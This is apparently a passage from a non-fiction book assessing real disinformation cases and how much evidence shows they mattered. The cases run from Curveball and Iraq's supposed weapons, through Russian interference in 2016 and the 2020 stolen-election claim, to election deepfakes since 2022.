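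The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball, saying among other things that he spoke no English. An American official who met him in May 2000 found that he spoke it very well and was badly hungover. Satellite pictures later showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites.

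In the autumn of 2002 a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the German intelligence service and asked for access to Curveball. The representative called Curveball "crazy", worried that he was a fabricator, and warned that the service would deny all this in public. That December one of the division chief's officers argued at a heated meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed and technically accurate, and prevailed. Powell spent long meetings at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful material from his speech, but nobody told him about the argument.

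According to *Misinformed* (Ferguson, 2023), Curveball admitted in a 2011 television interview that he had made up everything he told the Germans. He answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether he had wanted to destroy Saddam.

The October estimate attributed its claim about mobile factories to several sources, but apart from Curveball there were only three, with one report each. One of the three recanted after the war. Another had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned colleagues in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. But the agency forgot to withdraw his report, so analysts began using it again two months later, and it ended up in Powell's speech.

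The claim that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme did not depend on anyone lying. In 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength tubes. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew much more about centrifuges, thought they were for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same material and exact dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The IAEA investigated in Iraq and agreed with the Department of Energy.

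Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. CIA analysts took this as a cover story, and then read any evidence for rockets as a sign of how thorough the cover was. The estimate also cited the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how badly Iraq wanted them. But an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 a tube for a less demanding specification.

The Department of Energy still joined the majority in concluding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the reports about Niger were among its reasons. Only the State Department's bureau dissented. An Energy analyst told the WMD Commission there had been no political pressure, but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". This is some of the best evidence that institutions leaned towards the answer they thought was wanted, even when nobody ordered them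 to.

### Exiles, officials and newspapers

The Iraqi National Congress openly wanted an American invasion. Its leader, Ahmad Chalabi, had lobbied for the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998, which made removing Saddam official American policy, and the group qualified for support under the act. Ferguson describes how Chalabi brought defectors to both journalists and officials. In December 2001 Judith Miller of the New York Times reported false claims by one of these defectors, Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, who said he had worked on secret facilities for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and had visited at least 20 of them.

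Chalabi had introduced al-Haideri to government officials as well, so a reporter who called an official to check such a story might hear it confirmed by someone who had got it from the same source. Some defectors later confessed that they had taken their material from Western news reports, which means reporters were sometimes hearing claims the press had already published. One former CIA officer was "positive" that Chalabi's group had introduced Curveball to the Germans, but others have played down the connection.

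Officials used the newspapers in much the same way. On 8 September 2002 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that Iraq was seeking aluminium tubes for centrifuges. That morning Cheney cited the story on NBC's *Meet the Press*. Although he could not discuss secret intelligence on television, he could discuss a published story. Viewers heard the same claim from the vice president and the country's most prestigious newspaper, and had no way of knowing that both were relying on the same disputed analysis. As with tobacco, looking for other coverage would not have helped them much.

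In 2004 the New York Times and the Washington Post acknowledged failings in their coverage. In May the Times's editors wrote that some of it "was not as rigorous as it should have been" and that the paper had fallen for misinformation from exiles, which officials who favoured intervention had often been eager to confirm. In August the Post published a review of its own work, in which its executive editor, Leonard Downie, said he had been wrong not to put more of the sceptical stories on the front page.

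### What Americans believed

*Misperceptions, the Media and the Iraq War* (Kull, Ramsay and colleagues, 2003), a University of Maryland study, is the best-known evidence about what the public believed. It used three polls with 3,334 respondents, conducted from June to September 2003, to look for three false beliefs: that the United States had found clear evidence that Saddam was working closely with al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001; that it had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq; and that most people in the world favoured the war.

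Of the 1,362 people who answered all three questions, 60% held at least one of these false beliefs. Support for the war was 23% among people who held none, 53% among those who held one, 78% among those who held two and 86% among those who held all three.

These polls can't show that the false beliefs produced support for the war. The interviews took place after the invasion, and two of the beliefs were about what the Americans had found since, so those two cannot explain why anyone backed the war beforehand. As with the papal endorsement, the support may have come before the belief, or loyalty to a politician may have led to both. Kull accepts in Nieman Reports' *The Press and Public Misperceptions About the Iraq War* that the correlation does not prove cause, though he thinks support would probably have been lower if fewer people had been mistaken.

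An earlier poll, from February 2003, avoids the timing problem but not the other two. Of those who thought Iraq was directly involved in the September 11 attacks, 58% would have agreed with going to war without UN approval, compared with 25% of those who saw no connection between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

People's choice of news source seems to have made some difference. Among those who relied mainly on Fox News, 80% had at least one of the three false beliefs, compared with 23% of those who relied on public broadcasting. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for party, education and attitudes to the president, though viewers who choose Fox may differ in ways that surveys don't measure. Official statements also reached the public with little challenge. When Bush claimed in May 2003 to have found banned weapons, the Washington Post put the claim in a front-page headline. By then, American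 forces had captured two trailers that Curveball thought resembled the germ factories he had described, but investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

Becker, McCutcheon and Vlad (2006), in *Who Really Thinks Saddam Was Personally Involved?*, doubt that the media or the government persuaded many people. They used seven Gallup polls that asked whether Saddam was personally involved in the September 11 attacks. In August 2002, 53% thought he was, and the figure was about the same just before the invasion, after months of official speeches. By March 2006 it had fallen to 39%. It fell among both Republicans and Democrats and at every level of education, but if news coverage had been correcting people, the better educated should have changed their minds faster.

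The belief also became more common in December 2003, just after American troops captured Saddam, although the capture provided no evidence about the attacks. Becker and colleagues suggest that many people may have formed an opinion of the war first and then chosen facts to support it.

This is a good argument against the idea that the government persuaded the public to blame Saddam for September 11, but a weaker one against the idea that official hints kept alive a suspicion that would otherwise have faded. It also doesn't address beliefs about Iraq's weapons. Before the invasion, overwhelming majorities of Americans believed that Iraq had them, so pollsters had few doubters to compare with believers.

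### Deception or error?

Curveball and whoever forged the Niger papers were lying. The long argument since has been about the politicians who repeated such claims.

The case for sincere error is fairly strong. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure on the agencies, and the analysts it interviewed all denied that pressure had changed their judgements. Other major intelligence services also thought Iraq had the weapons. A leader who knew that Iraq had none would have expected the invasion to reveal this within months. In Britain, the Butler review found no deliberate distortion. The Chilcot inquiry, which reported in 2016, was harsher. It found that the government had presented its judgements about the threat "with a certainty that was not justified", but it did not accuse Blair of lying.

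Critics reply that the deception lay in how politicians used the intelligence, which the commission had no authority to examine. *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004) describes the Senate committee's finding that the CIA's public paper on Iraq's weapons exaggerated the classified evidence Congress had received days earlier. *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (Prados) shows that a draft of this paper existed in July 2002, before anyone had begun the estimate it was supposed to summarise. In *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report*, Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator on the committee, accused the administration of "exaggerating and manipulating" the agencies' conclusions. In 2008 the committee compared officials' speeches with the intelligence. It found that most of the claims about weapons matched what the agencies had reported but left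 out their doubts, while the claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda did not match the intelligence.

Bush and Blair probably believed that Iraq had the weapons, but officials made the evidence sound much stronger than it was. In August 2002 Cheney said "we now know" that Saddam had resumed his efforts to get nuclear weapons. Five weeks later, most US intelligence agencies reached the same conclusion with only moderate confidence, and the State Department's analysts rejected it. Officials can sincerely believe a conclusion and still be careless about whether they describe the evidence truthfully. That carelessness is enough to make some of these statements disinformation.

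The Bush administration plainly did not need the Niger papers to go to war, and it might have done so without Curveball's claims too. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, proposed attacking Iraq within days of the September 11 attacks, before the CIA had heard about Niger. ElBaradei exposed the forgery twelve days before the invasion, but this did not delay it. Members of Congress, however, had asked for the October estimate so that they could read it before they voted, and Blair rested his case to the House of Commons on Iraq's weapons. He would probably have lost that vote if most members had thought Iraq had none.

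## Two American elections: Russian interference in 2016 and the stolen-election claim of 2020

Before the invasion of Iraq, a false report could matter because a few hundred officials and legislators acted on it. Millions of people decide an election, so it is much harder to trace the result to any one falsehood. In 2016 Russia ran two operations to hurt Hillary Clinton and help Donald Trump. Staff at a company in St Petersburg posed as ordinary Americans on social media, while Russian military intelligence stole genuine emails from Democrats and leaked them. The evidence about the effects of these operations is very different, though people often treat them as one. In 2020 the most important falsehood was President Trump's claim that he had won the election.

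### The Internet Research Agency

The company was the Internet Research Agency (IRA), owned by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Vladimir Putin. It sent two employees to the United States in 2014 to gather information, and its running costs reached about $1.25 million a month, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. Its staff invented American identities and produced more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. Early press reports concentrated on the 3,400 or so advertisements they also bought, but these cost only about $100,000 over two years.

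The accounts almost always favoured Trump over Clinton, but most of their posts were about divisive subjects such as race, immigration and guns. They targeted black Americans more than any other group. A Facebook page called Blacktivist drew 11.2 million engagements. Other posts urged black voters to boycott the election or gave them wrong instructions for voting, according to CyberScoop's *Russian disinformation ops were bigger than we thought*. The most popular fake group, United Muslims of America, had over 300,000 followers by mid-2017, according to Lawfare's *What the Mueller Report Tells Us About Russian Influence Operations*.

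Some Americans signed petitions, taught self-defence classes and helped to organise rallies at the request of the invented activists. Trump's campaign helped to promote some of the rallies. The invented activists therefore did affect behaviour, but the effect was tiny compared with the scale of an election.

Facebook estimated that 126 million people could have seen IRA content over two years, and that number came to represent the whole threat. Duncan Watts and David Rothschild pointed out in Columbia Journalism Review's *Don’t blame the election on fake news. Blame it on the media* that Facebook users saw 11 trillion posts over the same period, or about 87,000 for every Russian one. This ratio is too high, because they divided posts by people, and many of the 126 million will have seen more than one IRA post. But even if each had seen a hundred, the ratio would still be nearly 900 to one.

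### Matching tweets to voters

The best evidence on what the fake accounts achieved comes from Twitter, which later published lists of accounts it had traced to foreign governments. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined those lists with a survey by the polling company YouGov. YouGov questioned the same 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again up to the end of October, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The respondents also gave their Twitter names, so the researchers could collect the 1.2 billion posts that the accounts each respondent followed had made in the eight months before the election, and identify those from the IRA.

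By this measure, about 63% of users, or 32 million Americans, could have seen at least one IRA post. But 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median respondent's feed contained no IRA posts. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who were likely to vote for Trump anyway.

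Eady and colleagues looked at whether people with more IRA posts in their feeds changed their survey answers more between April and the election. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes the influence of fixed traits, such as upbringing. The survey asked about ideology, eight issues (including the border wall and Trump's proposed ban on Muslims entering the country), and how far apart respondents thought the candidates were. IRA exposure had no meaningful relationship with any of these. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation.

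Nor did they find an effect on votes. Their central estimate is that the IRA's tweets lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. To win, Clinton needed Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Trump's widest margin among them was Wisconsin's 0.77 points. (The paper calls this Trump's closest margin of victory, but Michigan's was about 0.2.)

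The top of the interval, a gain of 0.78 points, applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of adults. Because each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, a gain of that size would have changed the margin across the whole electorate by roughly a third of a point. Twitter posts alone therefore probably did not decide the election, unless their influence was much stronger in those three states than elsewhere.

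The study has limits. Users were not exposed to the tweets at random, and the researchers knew what was in people's feeds but not what they read. One per cent of the sample is about 15 people, so a few heavy users could have strongly influenced some of the estimates, though the results were much the same when the researchers asked only whether a person had any IRA posts in their feed. A national sample of this size would also probably miss an effect confined to black voters in a few cities, whom the IRA was trying hardest to keep from voting. The study also did not cover Facebook or Instagram. Still, the low and uneven exposure, the much larger volume of other political news and the null results suggest that the effect was small, which also fits the field experiments on ordinary campaigning.

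### The stolen emails

In March 2016 the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, began breaking into the email accounts of Clinton campaign staff. The hackers used a fake message to trick an aide to John Podesta, the campaign chairman, and obtained some 60,000 of Podesta's emails, according to The Irish Times' *How Russian hackers hijacked the US election*. The GRU also broke into the Democratic National Committee's networks. It released the stolen material through two invented personas, DCLeaks and Guccifer 2.0, and then through WikiLeaks.

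The deception in this hack-and-leak was about who was releasing the documents and why. In July, WikiLeaks published emails in which committee staff favoured Clinton over her rival for the nomination, Bernie Sanders. The committee's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, resigned just before the party's convention. Her resignation was at least one undisputed result of the leak, so the theft was consequential by the standard of institutional outcomes before the general election.

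It is much harder to say whether it also changed the election. The *Mueller Report*, the special counsel's account of Russian interference, records that the first Podesta emails appeared on 7 October, the same day the public first saw a years-old video of Trump talking about women in graphic language. WikiLeaks then released more emails day after day until the election, and Trump gleefully quoted them at rallies, according to The New York Times' *The Perfect Weapon* (2016).

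The stolen emails reached the public mostly through newspapers and broadcasters. The New York Times admitted that every major publication, itself included, had run several stories based on them and so become "a de facto instrument of Russian intelligence". Poynter (2016) found this admission buried near the end of the paper's investigation. The emails were real and often newsworthy, and the reporters were not careless about accuracy, as some had been when covering Iraq's weapons. But the thieves chose whose emails the public would read and when, and nobody was publishing the Trump campaign's private correspondence for comparison.

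Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, has made the fullest case that this mattered. Trump won the presidency by about 78,000 votes in three states. In *Cyberwar*, she uses troll posts, polls, press coverage and decades of research on media effects to argue that Russian help was probably, though not certainly, decisive, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *In ‘Cyberwar,’ Jamieson Argues Russians Helped Secure Trump’s Victory*. In one chapter, *The Effect of Russian Hacking (and Troll Reinforcement) on Press Coverage*, she argues that the emails released on 7 October offset the Trump video and drew attention away from a statement that day in which the American government blamed Russia for the hacking. Debate moderators later based questions for Clinton on stolen material.

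This account of how the leak changed the news is plausible, but it doesn't show that the leak changed votes. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general who announced charges against twelve GRU officers, called the effect on the election "a matter of speculation". Jamieson (2018) disagrees in *How Russia cyber attacks helped Trump to the US presidency*, but concedes that the case will never be "iron-clad".

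The main difficulty is that another email story was running at the same time. The FBI had investigated Clinton for using a private server while secretary of state, and on 28 October its director, James Comey, announced that he was reopening the case. Gilmour, in *Here's how much WikiLeaks hurt Clinton*, describes the FBI inquiry and the WikiLeaks releases as the two main stories of that October. Many voters probably thought of both as "Clinton's emails", and some of the data don't separate them either. Watts and Rothschild cite a count of 65,000 sentences in mainstream outlets about Clinton's various email troubles and 40,000 about all of Trump's scandals, but the first figure includes both the server and the hacks.

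Their own count of the Times's front pages does separate the two stories. In the last ten weeks of the campaign, they counted only two front-page stories on Podesta's emails, but ten on the FBI inquiry in one six-day stretch. This suggests that Comey's letter is more likely than the leak to have changed the result. But one newspaper's front page is a poor measure of what voters across the country heard, and the leak may have made them more ready to think the worst of Clinton when Comey's letter arrived. Almost everyone was exposed to both stories, so there is no group of voters who missed the leak to compare with the rest. The election was also close enough that several things could each have changed the result.

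Newsrooms can treat stolen material differently. When hackers released emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign just before the 2017 French presidential election, French media were under a legal blackout, and the stories that followed were mostly about the hackers. Macron won easily, but he was already far ahead, so his win isn't evidence that the blackout saved him. Sullivan (2019), the Washington Post's media columnist, told American editors not to publish "weaponized gossip" and to emphasise who had stolen the material and why. In 2024, several news organisations declined to publish documents that Iranian hackers had taken from Trump's campaign.

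### The argument about exaggeration

Public fear came to centre on the fake accounts, for which there is the least evidence of an effect. Mueller and several congressional committees began investigations in 2017, according to CNN's *2016 Presidential Election Investigation Fast Facts* (2026). The social media companies handed over figures showing very large numbers of posts and users. Mueller's indictment of the IRA in February 2018 described invented Americans and staged rallies in vivid detail. Although it described only what the IRA had done, many readers took it as evidence that the operation had worked.

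Thomas Rid, Olga Belogolova, Lee Foster and Gavin Wilde argued in a 2024 essay that exaggerating disinformation operations helps the people who run them. Rid, Belogolova and Wilde explained the argument to Hendrix (2024) in *Don't Hype Disinfo, Say Disinfo Experts*. Rid, a historian of active measures, says Americans almost completely ignored Russian interference before the 2016 election and were overstating it within about a year. He also calls the fixation on social media a distraction, because the hack-and-leak was the more important operation.

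Part of their case is about incentives. Contractors in Moscow want their sponsors to think they are powerful, as Stasi officers did when they boasted to the Bulgarians about AIDS. Security firms around Washington also want their own clients to think the contractors are powerful. Before the 2018 midterm elections, the IRA put up a website whose address made its owner obvious, and told Americans they were "powerless" to stop it. The agency would not have done this if it wanted to influence voters secretly, but it might have if it wanted a fearsome reputation.

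Exaggeration can also lead people to blame foreigners for domestic arguments. When Belogolova worked on Russian operations at Facebook, policymakers sent her hashtags they thought were Russian, but most came from Americans talking to one another. In *From Panic to Policy* (2024), Wilde adds that leaders who think propaganda controls voters may lose faith in the public and neglect the real reasons people distrust institutions. The Atlantic's *The Bigger Threat Was Always Domestic* warns that treating online falsehoods as a national security threat invites blunt remedies, such as criminalising foreign broadcasters or shutting down the internet.

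Eady and colleagues take the argument furthest, suggesting that the IRA may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. Doubts about whether Trump won fairly in 2016 may have made claims of fraud easier to accept in 2020. Nobody has measured this effect, and it needs the same scrutiny as the claim that trolls elected Trump. The people who doubted the 2016 result were mostly Democrats, while those who doubted the 2020 result were mostly Republicans.

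Playing the threat down also does harm, as Rid and his colleagues acknowledge. Because the FBI handled the first intrusion in a low-key way, hackers were in the Democratic committee's network for nearly seven months before the committee's leaders heard about them. Belogolova worries that American agencies and social media companies now share less information, although only the agencies can see some operations. In *The Unhidden Hand*, Curlee (2026) argues that Russia's largest gains came in the ten years after 2016, when Trump dismantled defences against foreign interference and withheld aid from Ukraine. These gains came from Trump's victory, so they count as results of the operation only if it helped him win, and Curlee accepts that nobody can know whether it was decisive.

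Both sides can be right, because a government can work hard to catch an operation without believing that it changed votes. Officials could expose the IRA, prosecute the GRU and still say plainly that the fake accounts seem to have persuaded very few people.

### The claim that Trump won in 2020

Joe Biden beat Trump in November 2020 by seven million votes, and by 306 to 232 in the electoral college. Trump had said for months that he could lose only if the election was rigged. In the early hours after polling day, with millions of ballots uncounted, he said, "Frankly, we did win this election." His lawyers Rudy Giuliani and Sidney Powell, many Republican politicians and several television hosts made specific allegations of dead voters, forged ballots and machines that switched votes.

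The people who spread these claims did not need deepfakes. In one of the most damaging claims, Trump's allies said that genuine security footage from a counting centre in Atlanta showed workers pulling out suitcases of illegal ballots. Investigators found that the "suitcases" were ordinary ballot containers. Two of the workers, Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss, received so many threats that Freeman left her home. In 2023 a jury ordered Giuliani to pay them $148 million.

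Courts tested the claim unusually thoroughly. Trump and his supporters brought 64 cases, according to *Lost, Not Stolen*, a 2022 review by a group of conservative former judges, senators and lawyers. Judges heard 30 of them on the merits, and Trump's side won just one, over far too few ballots to change the outcome. Judges dismissed another 20 before any such hearing, which led to the false complaint that nobody had ever looked at the evidence. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge whom Trump had appointed, wrote in the Pennsylvania case that "calling an election unfair does not make it so." The Supreme Court refused to hear a suit by Texas against four states that Biden had won. Georgia recounted its five million ballots by hand, and Biden still won.

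Trump's attorney general, William Barr, said on 1 December 2020 that the Justice Department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the outcome. Trump went on making specific claims that his own officials had told him were false. He may have persuaded himself that he had won, but repeating those claims showed at least that he did not care whether they were true, which is enough to make them disinformation. Prosecutors charged him in 2023 over his attempts to overturn the result but dropped the case after he won the 2024 election, so no jury considered what he knew.

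### How many people believed it

In November 2020, about a third of Americans told Monmouth University pollsters that Biden had won only because of fraud. In June 2023, 30% still said so, including a large majority of Republicans. The political scientists Matthew Graham and Omer Yair tried several ways of drawing out more honest answers and found that most of these people believed the claim and were not just expressing loyalty to Trump.

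Supporters of a losing candidate often trust elections less, so some of this suspicion would have existed whatever Trump said. After Trump won in 2024, more than 80% of Republicans had confidence in the count. After his party lost the November 2026 midterms, 52% did, and fewer than half of Republican voters called those elections free and fair, according to NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results, but most GOP voters doubt they* (2026). A survey of 806 voters the month before, reported in Raderstorf and Kaplan's *NEW POLL* (2026), found that about one in five were firm election deniers.

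Some experimental evidence suggests that the claims themselves do damage. In late 2018 Nicolas Berlinski and colleagues showed randomly chosen participants tweets in which politicians alleged voter fraud without evidence. The tweets lowered participants' confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans, and adding fact-checks did not measurably restore it. The experiment tested only a few tweets over a few minutes, whereas Trump's supporters heard the 2020 claim from him for years.

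### The attack on the Capitol

Congress was due to certify Biden's victory on 6 January 2021. In December Trump had invited supporters to Washington for that day, tweeting, "Be there, will be wild!" At a rally that morning he repeated that the election was stolen and told the crowd to march to the Capitol. He said they should protest "peacefully and patriotically", and also that they had to "fight like hell" or they would not have a country any more. Thousands went, and many broke in. They injured about 140 police officers and stopped the certification for several hours. A police officer shot and killed one of them.

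The attack on the Capitol is far better evidence that disinformation affected behaviour than anything researchers have found for the IRA. The rioters targeted the building where, according to the stolen-election claim, officials were completing the theft that day, and many told the courts that they had believed the claim. Organised militant groups and weak police lines also contributed, and the great majority of believers stayed at home, but without the claim the rioters would have had no reason to be there.

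The institutional effects are more mixed. Congress certified the result that night, although 147 Republican members voted to reject some of Biden's electors. In 2022 Congress passed a law to make such objections harder. Prosecutors charged more than 1,500 people over the attack, and Trump pardoned nearly all of them when he returned to office in 2025.

### What Fox's hosts said in private

Some of the false stories claimed that Dominion's voting machines had switched votes from Trump to Biden. Dominion sued Fox News for defamation, and the lawsuit exposed Fox's internal messages, as earlier lawsuits had exposed the tobacco companies' documents. Tucker Carlson, Fox's most popular host, had written that Powell was lying. Sean Hannity, another host, testified about her theory, "I did not believe it for one second." In March 2023 the judge ruled that the statements about Dominion were false.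 The main question left for a jury was whether Fox had known this or recklessly ignored it. Fox settled in April for $787.5 million, just before the trial was to open.

The messages also show why Fox kept inviting such guests. Its viewers were furious that it had been the first to project a Biden win in Arizona, and executives feared losing them to Newsmax, a smaller rival friendlier to the fraud claims. So television encouraged the belief that the election was stolen, while viewers who already held it turned against networks that contradicted them.

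### Hidden accounts and a president

The IRA had to build an audience from nothing, under false names. Eady and colleagues found that by election day in 2016, between 75% and 80% of the exposures to foreign accounts in their data came through other people's retweets. Most users' feeds contained hardly any posts from these accounts. Trump, by contrast, had almost 89 million followers on Twitter, and news organisations reported what he said because he was the president. His supporters already trusted him, so he did not need information laundering. He could also tell them where and when to go, and he had allies in Congress and state governments who could take official action on the stolen-election claim.

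Twitter data fit this contrast. After the 2016 election, users' sharing of misinformation fell as soon as Trump won. In the 2020 cycle the rate was about five times as high, and it stayed high until the Capitol attack on 6 January 2021, according to Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol Reduced*. Several of the accounts that repeatedly spread false stories had hundreds of thousands or millions of followers, and Twitter rarely removed them before the attack, according to *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*.

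Within days of the January 6th attack, Twitter suspended Trump and removed some 70,000 other accounts. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024) analyzed a panel of more than 500,000 active users. The share of posts that linked to misinformation fell sharply after the removals. The removed accounts could no longer post it, their followers had less of it to pass on, and many other habitual sharers, such as QAnon followers, chose to leave.

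The researchers could not say how much of the fall the removals caused, because the attack and the news coverage of it also changed what people were posting. Some of the traffic probably moved to less regulated services such as Telegram and Gab. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that scholars still disagree about whether such bans work, partly because people may see more radical material on the services they move to.

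The study measured reach, and a fall in reach need not change what people already believe. Trump had been repeating the claim for two months by the time Twitter acted, and Monmouth's polls found that almost as many people believed it in June 2023 as in November 2020.

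## Deepfakes in elections and wars since 2022

Trump's claim that he won the 2020 election did not depend on fabricated video. Such video has since become easy to make, and people have tried using it in several wars and many election campaigns. In most of these cases nobody measured whether the fake changed what anyone did, so its effect is unknown. Eady and colleagues, by contrast, measured the effect of the Russian tweets of 2016 and found it small.

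### The Zelensky surrender video

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. It appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky at a lectern, telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. The head was too big for the body and the voice was too deep. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that a fake like this was coming, and Zelensky answered it the same day with a video of his own. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter took down copies.

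The video reached a large audience, though many people saw it in news reports about a fake. Nobody surveyed Ukrainian soldiers, so there is no figure for how many believed it. No one has reported a unit surrendering because of it. A lack of reports is usually weak evidence, but it is fairly good evidence here because Russian state television had a strong motive to show soldiers giving up on their president's orders.

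A more realistic video would probably not have lasted much longer. Soldiers take orders from their commanders, and a real surrender would have been the biggest news story in the world. Caulfield's test would therefore have exposed this fake, as it did the Trump arrest pictures. The video would have been more dangerous if Zelensky had been unable to reply. John Twomey and colleagues studied tweets about deepfakes from the first months of the war and found many people dismissing genuine footage as fake.

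### The Slovak recording

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread on Facebook and Telegram. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both immediately denied that the conversation had happened, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovak law banned campaigning in the last 48 hours before the vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Meta's rules on manipulated media at the time covered video but not audio.

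Robert Fico's party, Smer, won with 22.9% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18%. Fico had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, so the result mattered beyond Slovakia, and journalists and politicians abroad began to call the recording the first deepfake to swing a national election.

This claim rests partly on polls that had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. The most striking were exit polls, which interview people who have just voted. Anyone the recording had persuaded would have voted accordingly before being interviewed, so the recording can't explain why the exit polls differed from the count. Smer had led most of the pre-election polls for months, with Progressive Slovakia catching up near the end.

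Smer's winning margin of about 148,000 votes also weakens the claim. To produce that lead, the recording would have to have moved about 74,000 people, or 2.5% of voters, from Progressive Slovakia to Smer in two days. Even if Šimečka had finished first, he would have needed a coalition. Fico governed with the support of the third-placed party, Hlas, whose leader had been prime minister for Smer until 2020 and could have chosen Fico anyway.

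Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who examined the case in 2024, argued that the attention to AI obscured older causes, including Slovaks' low trust in their institutions and the domestic politicians who had spread similar stories for years. I would not go further than that in either direction, because nobody measured how many voters heard the recording, how many believed it, or whether any changed their vote.

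 A small effect remains possible, but there is no good reason to think the recording decided the election.

### The robocall in Biden's voice

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's Democrats got an automated call in a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had been working for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The magician said making it took less than 20 minutes and cost about a dollar. Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about the call.

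State investigators estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls were made. A dispute over the order of the primaries had kept Biden off the ballot, but his supporters wrote in his name. He won by more than 50,000 votes, so the call did not change who won.

Kramer's calls may still have kept some people at home. Phone companies keep records of whom they call and the state keeps records of who votes, so a researcher with both could have compared turnout among the people Kramer's system called with turnout among similar voters it missed. Nobody has published such a comparison. Experiments with ordinary recorded calls have generally found very little effect on turnout, so a large effect is unlikely.

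The institutional response was much bigger than the call. Within days, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, and sixteen states passed laws on AI, according to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024). The commission also fined Kramer $6 million, though a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Kramer said he had made the call to show why AI needed rules. If so, he got what he wanted, but because the technology alarmed people, not because anyone believed the message.

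### The pets of Springfield

The falsehood that did the most visible harm in the 2024 American campaign began as gossip. Roughly 12,000 to 20,000 Haitian immigrants had settled in and around Springfield, Ohio, a city of about 58,000, and local anger had turned on them after a Haitian driver caused a fatal school bus crash in 2023. In the summer of 2024 a resident posted in a Facebook group that Haitians had killed a neighbour's cat. She later admitted she had heard the story third-hand and regretted posting it.

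On 9 September JD Vance, Trump's running mate, repeated the rumour on social media. The Wall Street Journal reported that a city official told Vance's staff the same day that the rumour was baseless, but Vance left the post up. The next evening Trump told a debate audience of 67 million that immigrants in Springfield were "eating the cats". The rumour was misinformation when the resident spread it, and became disinformation when the campaign kept repeating it after the city had said it was false.

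Two days after the debate, bomb threats began to close the city's schools and public buildings. By 16 September Ohio's governor had counted at least 33, all hoaxes. Two colleges moved their classes online, the city cancelled a festival, and state police searched schools every morning. The mayor said the first threat used hateful language about Haitians. That and the timing make it very likely that the national attention caused the threats. Some came from abroad, so their senders may not have believed the story about the pets. But in a YouGov poll that month, about half of Trump's supporters called it definitely or probably true.

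Trump's supporters also posted AI-generated pictures of him cradling cats and ducks, and Republicans on a congressional committee shared one. The pictures were too obviously fake to pass as evidence. They made the rumour more fun to pass on and may have helped it spread, but Trump and Vance had already given it a far larger audience than any picture could.

### Forecasts of a deepfake deluge

More than half the world's people lived in countries that held major elections in 2024, and experts expected AI to cause serious trouble. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Tech Brew's *What happened to the 'AI election'?* (2024) reported that many had predicted the American presidential race would be the first "AI election", but found little clear-cut evidence that AI had made a difference. Meta reported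 that AI content made up less than 1% of the election and political misinformation its fact-checkers rated that year.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan, reviewed 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine Wired. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their own speeches. For each of the other 39, they estimated that producing something similar without AI, by hiring an impersonator, a video editor or someone skilled with Photoshop, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One supposed deepfake in the collection turned out to feature a hired actor.

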